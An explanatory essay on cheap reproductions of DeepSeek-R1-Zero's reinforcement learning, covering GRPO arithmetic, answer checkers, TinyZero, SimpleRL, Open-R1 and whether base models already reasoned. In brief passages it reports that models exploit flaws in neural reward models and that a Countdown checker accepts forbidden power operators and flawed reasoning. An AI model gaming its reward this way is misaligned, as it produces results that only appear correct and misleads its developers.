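# Low-cost reproductions of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning and how far their results can be trusted

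## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero did and what a reproduction has to show

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic problems, without giving it worked solutions to copy. The model wrote many answers to each problem, a program checked them, and each update made answers like the successful ones more likely. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) to thousands, and its score on a hard high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to above 70%. Other groups soon tried the method on far smaller models. Two weeks after the release, the first update from Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a public effort to rebuild DeepSeek's training pipeline, listed several such projects, including TinyZero, which cost under $30.

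A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Pretraining adjusts the model's numerical parameters until it predicts web pages, books and code well. The resulting base model continues text, so when given a question it may answer, or it may write five more questions of the same sort, and it often fails to stop. Developers usually turn it into an assistant by supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and then by reinforcement learning. A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. It helps because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, so later steps can use earlier results.

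DeepSeek left out the fine-tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied this method on ten open models in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, use the term "zero RL" for reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model. The broader term is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe. In RLVR the reward comes from a verifier, usually a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against tests. Such a program doesn't check the reasoning, and it can misjudge the answer. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" if the key has "1/2".

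### The experiment

DeepSeek has described the R1-Zero run twice, in a January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*, and in a revised *DeepSeek-R1* that matches the September 2025 article in *Nature*. The run started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on a significant amount of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. "Zero" therefore means only that DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, since the pretraining data already included worked solutions.

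DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise; for programming problems, it was based on test cases. The format reward was for using the tags. DeepSeek excluded proofs from the mathematics set because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided neural reward models (separate networks that score answers) because it had observed that the model being trained tends to exploit their flaws in large training runs. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

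The two versions report different results. The score on AIME 2024 rises from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January report and to 77.9% in the revised text. Both versions give 86.7% for majority voting, where the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, changed from 73.3% to 75.8%, while the results on MATH-500 and two programming benchmarks are the same in both versions. These unchanged scores fit poorly with the natural explanation for the higher AIME score, which is that it came from a later snapshot of the model. The figure to cite now is 77.9%, but researchers who published reproductions in early 2025 were working from 71.0%.

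Answer length rose along with the score. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both length and score to that change, so it overstates its case when it describes the increase in length as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". Otherwise, length climbed steadily without DeepSeek directly asking for longer answers. DeepSeek also published a now-famous extract in which an intermediate version of the model, partway through an equation with nested square roots, wrote "Wait, wait", called this an "aha moment", and started again from the beginning.

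The run was cheap for a large model. The *Nature* supplement reports that it took 101,000 hours on H800 chips (512 of them for about 198 hours) and cost $202,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Including DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that the company built with some added fine-tuning, the total was $294,000. These sums exclude the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the earlier trials on other hardware. TinyZero's $30 likewise covers only the reinforcement learning, not the base model, which somebody else had paid for.

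### One step of GRPO

The run used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced a year earlier (Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath*, 2024). The method commonly used before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and uses that prediction as the baseline for judging the actual result. GRPO removes the second network and calculates the baseline from the other answers to the same question. This saves a good deal of memory, which matters even more to a group with two rented chips than to DeepSeek.

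Suppose the model writes eight answers, or rollouts, to one question, and the verifier finds two of them correct. Those two earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0. GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout $i$ in the group of $G$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for each correct rollout and 0 for each wrong one, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a correct rollout has more influence on the update when correct rollouts are rare. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, whether or not it helped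 reach the answer.

The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ in rollout $i$ under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. GRPO maximizes the average over tokens and rollouts of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

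minus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in a correct rollout that began at a probability of 0.10 gains nothing further once it passes 0.12, and a token in a wrong rollout that began at 0.10 gets no further push down once it falls below 0.08. The limits are proportional, so they leave a rare token very little room in absolute terms, and this bias later became a candidate explanation for some odd results.

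Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the ratio is then 1. In *DeepSeekMath* the model made only one update per batch of answers, so the limits never applied. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them over 16 updates, so the limits could take effect in all but the first. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, it chose ε = 10, which lets a token's probability rise to 11 times its value at sampling and sets no lower limit. DeepSeek warned that lower values of ε can cut off learning for many tokens, while higher ones can make training unstable.

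If all eight rollouts are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the group contributes no gradient. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator.) Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with an accurate verifier. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discards them. This is one reason why the training questions have to suit the model. Zeng and colleagues found that zero RL fails when the problems are too hard for the base model to solve even occasionally.

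A format reward can produce an update even when every answer is wrong. If four of eight wrong answers have the right tags, the rewards are unequal, and the update teaches the model only to use the tags.

The formula uses only the rewards, which are ones and zeros, whether or not they reflect correctness. The two rewarded rollouts would still have advantages of +1.73 if they had been chosen at random.

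### The tests and the models

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students, who average about 38% on it. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can easily check it. The two exams each year have 15 questions each, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points and a single run is noisy. Zeng and colleagues report that one trained model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024 in a single run but averaged 24.0% over 32 runs. To reduce this noise, DeepSeek samples 64 answers per question and averages their scores.

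The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are the easier contests from which students qualify for AIME, and researchers mostly use the 2023 questions. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, an older collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Countdown is an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 49 from 4, 6 and 25 (25 + 4 × 6). A program can generate new puzzles indefinitely and check any proposed expression, so a model is unlikely to have seen a particular puzzle in pretraining. It may well have seen the contest questions, because they and their solutions are widely available online.

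Most of the later evidence comes from three families of models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models start at half a billion parameters, and a branch called Qwen2.5-Math had much additional pretraining on mathematics. Meta makes Llama. The Allen Institute for AI makes OLMo and publishes its pretraining data, so anyone can search that data for a test question.

Results depend heavily on the base model's family. On MATH-500, Zeng and colleagues measured 64.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning and 13.6% for the similarly sized Llama-3.1-8B. After training with the same hyperparameters, the two reached 78.2% and 23.0%. The early reproductions mostly used Qwen2.5, and Zeng and colleagues warn that it may not be representative, since its base models already follow instructions and check their own work, probably because Alibaba included so much synthetic text in pretraining.

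### What "reproduced" can mean

A claim to have reproduced R1-Zero can mean that the code runs, that the score rises, that the same behaviour appears, or that the results have the same cause. Each needs its own evidence, but people often present evidence for one as if it proved another.

Getting the code to run took real work because DeepSeek released its models, the code for running them and a sample of data, but not the training pipeline. Hugging Face added GRPO to its public training library within two weeks. Its published example trains a small Qwen model with a reward for writing completions about 20 characters long, which tests the software but has nothing to do with reasoning. Hugging Face also checked its measurements by re-scoring six models that DeepSeek had made by distillation (fine-tuning smaller models on R1's answers). Its MATH-500 scores were all within 3.3 points of DeepSeek's,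 which suggests that the scoring is reliable, though this check didn't test the training.

Scores seem easy to raise. Zeng and colleagues trained ten models on about 8,000 problems, and the average score improved for all of them. A model whose score rises may have become better at mathematics, or it may have learned to put its answer where the checker can read it and then stop. The test questions may have been in its pretraining data. The "before" score may also have been too low because the prompt suited the base model badly.

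Behaviour is harder to measure. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's answers and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. The answers also grew much longer, so the count alone doesn't show that the model reflected more often relative to their length. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and rose sharply only after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek raised the length limit. Zeng and colleagues argue that such keywords correlate only weakly with real checking and backtracking, and they used another language model, GPT-4o, to label the behaviours instead. By that measure, verification became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B changed little even though their scores rose. One of the Mistral models gave longer answers because it had started producing gibberish in several languages.

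DeepSeek attributes the gains to the reward for correct answers, which it says led the model to develop reasoning strategies. If that is right, the gains should disappear when the reward no longer depends on correctness. Repeating a successful run with a correct reward can't test this. DeepSeek's account also allows a more modest explanation. It says that exposure to reasoning in pretraining lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning can pick out and strengthen the good ones. On that reading, much of the gain is elicitation, meaning that the model more often uses an ability it already had.

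DeepSeek's smaller trials suggest that the base model matters at least as much as the algorithm. According to the *Nature* supplement, early attempts with a 7-billion-parameter and a 16-billion-parameter model "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME, and DeepSeek advises others to use large models. Yet the same document reports a success with Qwen2-Math-7B, which is no bigger. DeepSeek chose that model because it came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data could not contain such a model's output. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Memorized answers can't explain the 2025 score, because those questions did not exist when Alibaba released the base model. But without a comparison to the base model before training,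 we can't tell how much of the 18.1% came from the training.

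## January to April 2025: the first low-cost reproductions

TinyZero appeared within days of DeepSeek-R1. Jiayi Pan, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, and five colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on Countdown. The run used two GPUs and cost less than $30. Pan and colleagues claim in the README for their code, *TinyZero* (2025), that the model "develops self-verification and search abilities all on its own". The README's advice on running out of memory includes a setting for a critic, a second network that PPO needs and GRPO doesn't, so the published script ran PPO. Its similarities to DeepSeek's run were the kind of reward and the start from a base model.

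### How a program scores a Countdown answer

Philipp Schmid's tutorial *Mini-R1* (2025) repeats the experiment with GRPO on Pan's puzzles. It includes the full code for its checker, so we can score an answer by hand, though TinyZero's checker may differ in the details.

Suppose the puzzle gives the numbers 19, 36, 55 and 7 and asks for 65, and the model puts 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 between its answer tags. The checker pulls every whole number out of that text, sorts them, and finds that they match the four numbers in the puzzle. It then checks that the text contains only digits, decimal points, brackets, spaces and the signs for the four operations. Finally it runs the text as Python, gets 65, and awards 1 point. A separate function awards another point for having the tags in the right order, so this answer earns 2. An answer of 55 + 36 − 7 − 18 earns only the format point, because 18 isn't among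 the numbers given. An answer without tags earns nothing.

The checker ignores the reasoning. In one of Schmid's test cases, the reasoning contains 55 + 36 − 19 + 7, which equals 79, but the expression in the tags is correct, so the answer gets full marks. During training, the model had to make 78 from 39, 16 and 55. It tried 55 + 39 − 16, miscalculated it as 68 and rejected it, then accepted 55 − 16 + 39, which is the same sum in another order. It received the same reward as for a flawless solution.

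The filter also allows consecutive operator signs. Python reads two asterisks as a power, so a model given the numbers 2 and 3 could reach 8 by writing `2**3`, although the prompt permits only the four basic operations. The Countdown checker in Oumi, another open training library, uses the same filter.

The reward point for correct formatting matters most early in training. Schmid sampled eight answers to each puzzle. If one is right, four are wrong but have good tags, and three have broken tags, the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 respectively. Their mean is 0.75 and their standard deviation about 0.66, which gives advantages of +1.89 for the right answer, +0.38 for the well-formatted wrong ones and −1.13 for the rest. The update therefore makes the four well-formatted wrong answers more likely. Schmid's model had learned the format by about step 50. It solved around 25% of puzzles at step 100, 40%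 at step 200 and 50% at step 450, when he stopped.

That run took about six hours on four H100 chips, or 24 GPU-hours, which would cost $48 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. Schmid chose the instruction-tuned version of the 3B model because it already followed the prompt format. Starting from a tuned model meant the run wasn't zero RL. Training became unstable after about 150 steps with the learning rate and drift penalty from *DeepSeekMath*, so he had to lower both.

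### What TinyZero's model learned

Pan's group tried several model sizes. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, failed. As Tom's Hardware reported in *AI research team claims to reproduce DeepSeek core technologies for $30*, it guessed once and stopped, whether or not the guess was right. From 1.5 billion parameters upward, the models learned to propose an answer, check it and revise it. Those with 3 to 7 billion found the answer in fewer steps. The group also tried multiplication, where the model instead split the product into easier parts.

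This seems to conflict with DeepSeek's early trials, in which models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve. But DeepSeek measured improvement on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the small models tended to repeat themselves as their answers on that test grew longer, and that the longer answers were no more accurate.

Longer responses can improve results much more easily on Countdown. Pan's puzzles have three or four numbers. Four numbers allow 24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place the brackets, which makes at most 7,680 expressions, many of them equivalent. Three numbers allow only 192. The model can test each expression with simple arithmetic, so it does well by trying one after another until something works. After about step 200, Schmid's model moved towards this method, listing combinations and checking them instead of reasoning in full sentences.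 He suggested that training on this one game may just push a model towards the most effective way to play it. Proposed answers to contest problems are usually harder to check. So although the model does check its own work on Countdown, this is weak evidence that it would do so usefully on other tasks.

There is some evidence that training on Countdown transfers to other tasks. *Reinforcement Learning is all You Need* (March 2025) also describes training a 3B model on Countdown with pure reinforcement learning, and that model beat its baselines on four of five benchmarks. The paper reports no correlation between response length and reasoning quality, which is evidence against treating increasingly long answers as a sign of better thinking, as much of the early discussion did.

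Pan and colleagues wrote in the README that a paper was coming, and the citation they give there is to the code repository. The evidence they released with the code was a full training log and a thread on X.

### SimpleRL

The second early project, SimpleRL, used real mathematics problems. It came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology group that later wrote *SimpleRL-Zoo*. *7B Model and 8K Examples* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), released on 25 January 2025, describes a run that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The group trained the model on about 8,000 problems from MATH with their final answers, and based the reward on fixed rules that checked the answer. It used PPO and sampled eight answers per problem. The group had finished many of its experiments before DeepSeek-R1 came out, so SimpleRL is partly an independent discovery of the same method, which I find more reassuring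 than a copy.

The group published these scores, in percent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Base, fine-tuned on the same 8,000 problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | SimpleRL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| MATH-500 | 52.4 | 54.6 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| AMC | 52.5 | 22.5 | 50.6 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math | 12.9 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 16.4 | 19.6 | 40.7 | 37.6 |
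| Average | 30.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 | 48.8 |

Reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems raised the average score by almost 19 points, which surprised the group. The comparison with fine-tuning is the most informative part because both methods used the same base model and problems. Fine-tuning lowered the average, while reinforcement learning raised every score.

The claim that SimpleRL-Zero outperforms Alibaba's instruction-tuned model is weaker. SimpleRL-Zero is behind on three of the five tests, and its higher average comes from AIME and AMC. On AIME, it scored 33.3% against 13.3%, a difference of ten correct answers to four out of 30 questions. Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers, as we would expect from a single run. The AMC scores probably come from two versions of the test. Those for the group's own models are all multiples of 2.5, which fits a set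 of 40 questions. The instruction-tuned model's 50.6 can't come from one run on 40 questions, but it matches 42 correct answers out of 83.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that competing models used at least 50 times more data. That comparison counts only data used after pretraining, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on a great deal of extra mathematics by then.

Answers got shorter at first and then longer. Zeng and colleagues explain that the base model tended to write program code along with its text, and that training quickly discouraged this. In the project's repository, hkust-nlp's *Simple Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, they say they didn't let any model run code during testing. That rule would put a base model that tends to solve problems with code at a disadvantage, so some of the 19 points may come from the model learning to stop writing code.

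The group gives no price, but it reports using 32 A100 or H100 chips for about a day and a half to run 120 training steps. At $2 per GPU-hour, the roughly 1,150 GPU-hours would cost $2,300. About 60 steps were enough for satisfactory results, which would bring the cost below $1,600. This is still cheap for a research project, though it is roughly 50 or more times what TinyZero cost.

A second model, trained on long worked solutions before the reinforcement learning, had a slightly higher average of 50.9 but a lower AIME score of 26.7.

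### Open-R1 and the case for distillation

Hugging Face had the larger aim of rebuilding everything DeepSeek had not released. The plan for Open-R1 had three steps. The first was to replicate DeepSeek's distilled models by collecting a large set of R1's answers and fine-tuning small models on them. The second was to replicate the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, with new datasets for mathematics, reasoning and code. The third was to go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages of training, as DeepSeek had done for R1.

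Hugging Face declared the first step complete on 26 May 2025. By then it had released three datasets of answers generated with R1. OpenR1-Math-220k came out in February. CodeForces-CoTs followed in March, with about 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems, and Mixture-of-Thoughts in May, with 350,000 verified answers across mathematics, code and science. The final model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Mixture-of-Thoughts, according to Hugging Face's model card, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*. It scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled 7B model in the same comparison. It was also slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, but 4.5 points behind on MATH-500.

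The other two steps remain open. For the second, Hugging Face built a GRPO training script and reward functions that run a model's code against test cases in a sealed environment. In a May 2025 talk about the project, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*, project researcher Lewis Tunstall devoted three slides to a "code verifiability crisis" and marked the third step as work in progress. A year later, the README still listed only the first step as complete, and its newest announcement was from May 2025. So Open-R1, the best-known attempt at a full reproduction, has reproduced DeepSeek's distillation but hasn't announced a reproduction of R1-Zero.

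Distillation came first partly for practical reasons. R1's answers averaged about 6,000 tokens in one public dataset, and some ran past 20,000. Hugging Face expected this to make GRPO difficult, since the trainer has to generate such answers repeatedly and hold a lot of data in memory for each update. Distillation needs the long answers to be generated only once. Hugging Face generated them on 32 H100 chips, after finding that 16 could handle only eight requests at a time, and anyone can reuse them.

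Distillation also gives the small model far more to learn from. Fine-tuning on a 6,000-token answer provides 6,000 examples of which token should come next, while GRPO provides a single reward for the same answer. On a problem that the small model never solves, that reward carries no information, but R1's answer still shows it a solution.

DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps with 512 answers per step, which comes to over 5 million answers. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning at all. The scores are in percent:

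| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The copy trained with reinforcement learning roughly matched QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. The distilled copy scored higher than the reinforcement-learning copy on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. DeepSeek concludes that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones.

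The comparison doesn't match the two methods for computing power or training questions, and it leaves out what the teacher cost. Someone has to train R1 before anyone can distil it, and DeepSeek itself says that going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. But for a group that just wants a good small model, the advice seems right. SimpleRL-Zero and OpenR1-Distill-7B both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and they scored 33.3% and 52.7% on AIME 2024. (The two groups tested differently, so the exact gap isn't reliable.)

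Distillation is of little use for testing whether reinforcement learning produces reasoning, because a distilled model that writes "wait" and goes back to check a step has been trained on thousands of examples of R1 doing the same.

### Larger open recipes

Other groups scaled up the reinforcement learning itself. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is the closest to a direct reproduction because it starts from Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in DeepSeek's comparison. It reports higher scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond than the model DeepSeek trained from the same base with reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores and answer length both rose with training, as they had for R1-Zero.

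The recipe is plainer than DeepSeek's in one respect and more elaborate in another. It drops the penalty for drifting away from the reference model. It also uses PPO, with the two settings that control how credit spreads over an answer (λ and γ) both at 1. With those values the advantage of the token at position $t$ is simply

$$A_t = R - V_t$$

where $R$ is the reward for the finished answer and $V_t$ is the critic's prediction of that reward from the text so far. Unlike in GRPO, the advantage can change along the answer, so a token written when success already looked likely gets less credit than one written when it looked doubtful.

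TinyZero, SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero all raised scores with PPO, and Schmid's tutorial did so with GRPO, so neither algorithm can have been essential for raising scores.

DeepScaleR and DAPO belong to the same wave, and their training questions were reused in later work. According to RLinf's *GRPO training for Math Reasoning*, a guide to another training library, the AReaL-boba dataset combines questions from DeepScaleR, Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and several other sources, leaving out those that are too simple. Pooling questions saves work, but it makes later projects less than fully independent of earlier ones, because an error in one collection's answer key can end up in several training runs.

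### What $30 bought

Journalists claimed more for TinyZero than Pan did. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* opened by claiming that the team had reproduced DeepSeek's "viral AI chatbot". Tom's Hardware referred more carefully to R1-Zero's "core technologies". Pan's post, which The Independent quoted, was narrower still: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works". He also said that testing the approach on general reasoning would take far more computing power and cost much more than $30.

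TinyZero's model has less than 1/200 of R1's parameters, and the group trained it to solve arithmetic puzzles. The README gives no scores for the model on AIME, MATH-500 or any other benchmark that DeepSeek reported, so readers couldn't use it to judge how close the model came to R1-Zero, let alone to the chatbot.

The price comparison was also flawed. The Independent compared the $30 with the "less than $6 million" that DeepSeek said it had spent on its model. A better comparison is with the $202,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, since neither figure includes the cost of a base model. That is still nearly 7,000 times as much, but most of the difference comes from the reproduction's much smaller model and much easier task.

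Pan's group did show that the basic loop of sampling, checking and updating works on hardware that a student can rent, and that it produces visible search and self-correction on one suitable task. SimpleRL extended this to competition mathematics. But nearly all the evidence came from one family of models, Qwen2.5, versions of which were the starting point for TinyZero, Mini-R1, SimpleRL, Open-R1's distilled model and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The exception on Hugging Face's early list was a demonstration by Will Brown, who got a minimal training curve from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. These projects would all have found the behaviors they were looking for if Qwen2.5 already had them before the training.

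## February to May 2025: how much the base models could already do

The early reproductions did not show whether reinforcement learning had taught Qwen2.5 models to check their work or whether the models already did so. Four papers from March and April 2025 examined base models before and after this training, and all four included models other than Qwen2.5.

### Ten base models and one recipe

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues trained their ten models with GRPO and paid 1 point for a correct answer, with nothing for format. The problems came from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The recipe was a little less uniform than "one recipe" suggests. Weaker models got easier problems, some of them got a simpler prompt, and models above 14 billion parameters had a drift penalty ten times larger. Averages over six mathematics tests, in percent, were as follows for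 five of the models:

| Base model | Training problems | Average before | Average after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | easy | 5.3 | 18.6 | 21.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 79.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6 | 49.6 | 78.6 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3 | 55.2 | 88.2 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2 | 59.5 | 65.5 | 90.2 |

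All five models gained 11 to 22 points, but the gains came from different tests. About two thirds of Mistral-7B's gain came from GSM8K, and the model solved no AIME question in its single run. More than half of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from the AMC and AIME contests. Its AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 runs, rose from 0.3% to 15.6%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at 0.2%. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored nearly twice as high as Llama did afterwards.

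Some of the "before" scores look too low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was pretrained on a lot of extra mathematics, yet it scored 23 points below the general Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school problems. The extra mathematics is unlikely to have made it worse at these problems, so the prompt probably suited it badly. If so, part of its 22-point gain was recovery from the unsuitable prompt. Decoding also differed, except in the 32-run AIME averages, because the base models always took their most probable next token while the trained models sampled at random from their probabilities.

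The group's tests outside mathematics provide similar evidence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, Mistral-Small-24B rose from 31.7% to 78.8% after training on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Those problems contain no law or medicine, so the model must have already had most of the knowledge but failed to turn it into usable answers. Zeng and colleagues present the gain as generalization, but it seems to be the clearest case of elicitation in their results.

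They also tried deducting a point for any answer outside the required box. Llama-3.1-8B's answers then kept getting longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. A weak base model often ignores the format, so the penalty also applied to many correct answers.

### Whether checking has to come first

Mistral-Small-24B rarely checked its work before training, unlike most of the larger Qwen2.5 models. During training, checking and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50% of its answers to OlympiadBench problems, as labelled by GPT-4o. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution back into the original expression, found that it failed a condition, and tried another possibility.

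Answers got longer in nine of the ten models, whether or not they came to contain more reflection. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved the most of all the Qwen models without lengthening its answers. (It can only handle about 4,000 tokens at once, so it had little room.)

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked whether such habits make training work better. They used TinyZero's code to train Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same settings (PPO, four answers per puzzle and 250 steps). Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

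The group looked for four habits:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- subgoal setting, or splitting the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working back from the target to the given numbers

Before training, Qwen2.5-3B showed all four habits more often than Llama-3.2-3B did, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, a model over 20 times its size. The two families differ in many other ways, so this could have been a coincidence. To check, the group gave Llama the habits and ran the training again.

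Anthropic's Claude-3.5-Sonnet wrote Countdown solutions that contained chosen combinations of the habits. After the group briefly fine-tuned Llama on these solutions and applied the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama matched or beat Qwen. Two control versions ruled out the idea that Llama had only needed more room to write. One used an empty chain of thought and the other used meaningless filler as long as the real examples, and both left Llama at roughly 30 to 35%. In another version, every example showed the habits but reached a wrong answer, and Llama did just as well as with correct examples.

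When the examples had contained all four habits, reinforcement learning then made verification and backtracking more common and the other two less common.

Examples from one game might teach only that game, so the group also tried changing the pretraining. They used a Qwen model to pick out mathematical web pages that showed the habits, and a control set that mostly lacked them. The same model rewrote both sets in a question, thought and answer format, at 8.3 million tokens each. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama learned Countdown about as well as Qwen, but after the control set it improved only a little. Because Qwen rewrote both sets, its style can't explain the difference.

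These experiments are more convincing than a comparison of model families because they change the suspected cause and hold most other things fixed. However, they all use Countdown, a task where search is unusually helpful. Gandhi and colleagues also call the habits necessary, which is hard to reconcile with Mistral-Small-24B unless a trace of them is enough, as it may well be. Zeng and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per batch, so a habit found in one answer out of 500 would appear about 16 times in each batch. If those answers were right more often than the rest, training could make the habit common.

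Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can lower its final score. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on a popular collection of general instructions, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Its average score was 49.6% without the fine-tuning, 44.6% after 20 steps of it and 34.0% after 4,000. Fine-tuning on short, tidy mathematics solutions also did harm and made the trained model check its work less often. Gandhi's examples, by contrast, were full of failed attempts and corrections, which ordinary worked solutions leave out.

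Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that pretraining matters on contest mathematics as well. Reinforcement learning raised the average score of Llama-3.2-3B only from 3.3% to 6.8%. With extra pretraining on mathematical text beforehand, the score rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. With a further round of pretraining on questions joined to their answers, it rose from 0.14% to 20.7%. This last version had the lowest score before reinforcement learning and the highest after it, so a base model's score can be a very poor guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning.

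### The "aha moment" in untrained models

Sceptics had already pointed out that the base models in the reproductions used self-reflective words before reinforcement learning, but they had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own hardware with 500 MATH questions in DeepSeek's template. Its answers contained "Aha!" and "wait", and one about Pascal's triangle included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

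To count such cases, the group searched the answers for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and also had GPT-4o-mini judge each answer. They left out "wait" because it gave too many false positives. They counted an answer as reflective only if both methods flagged it. The judge had a separate category for answers containing only Python code, a style that later mattered in the experiments with random rewards.

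Nearly all the base models reflected on some questions. The test was lenient, since a question counted if just one of eight answers contained any reflection. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so training made the behaviour more frequent, but DeepSeek's famous extract is not evidence that the behaviour was new.

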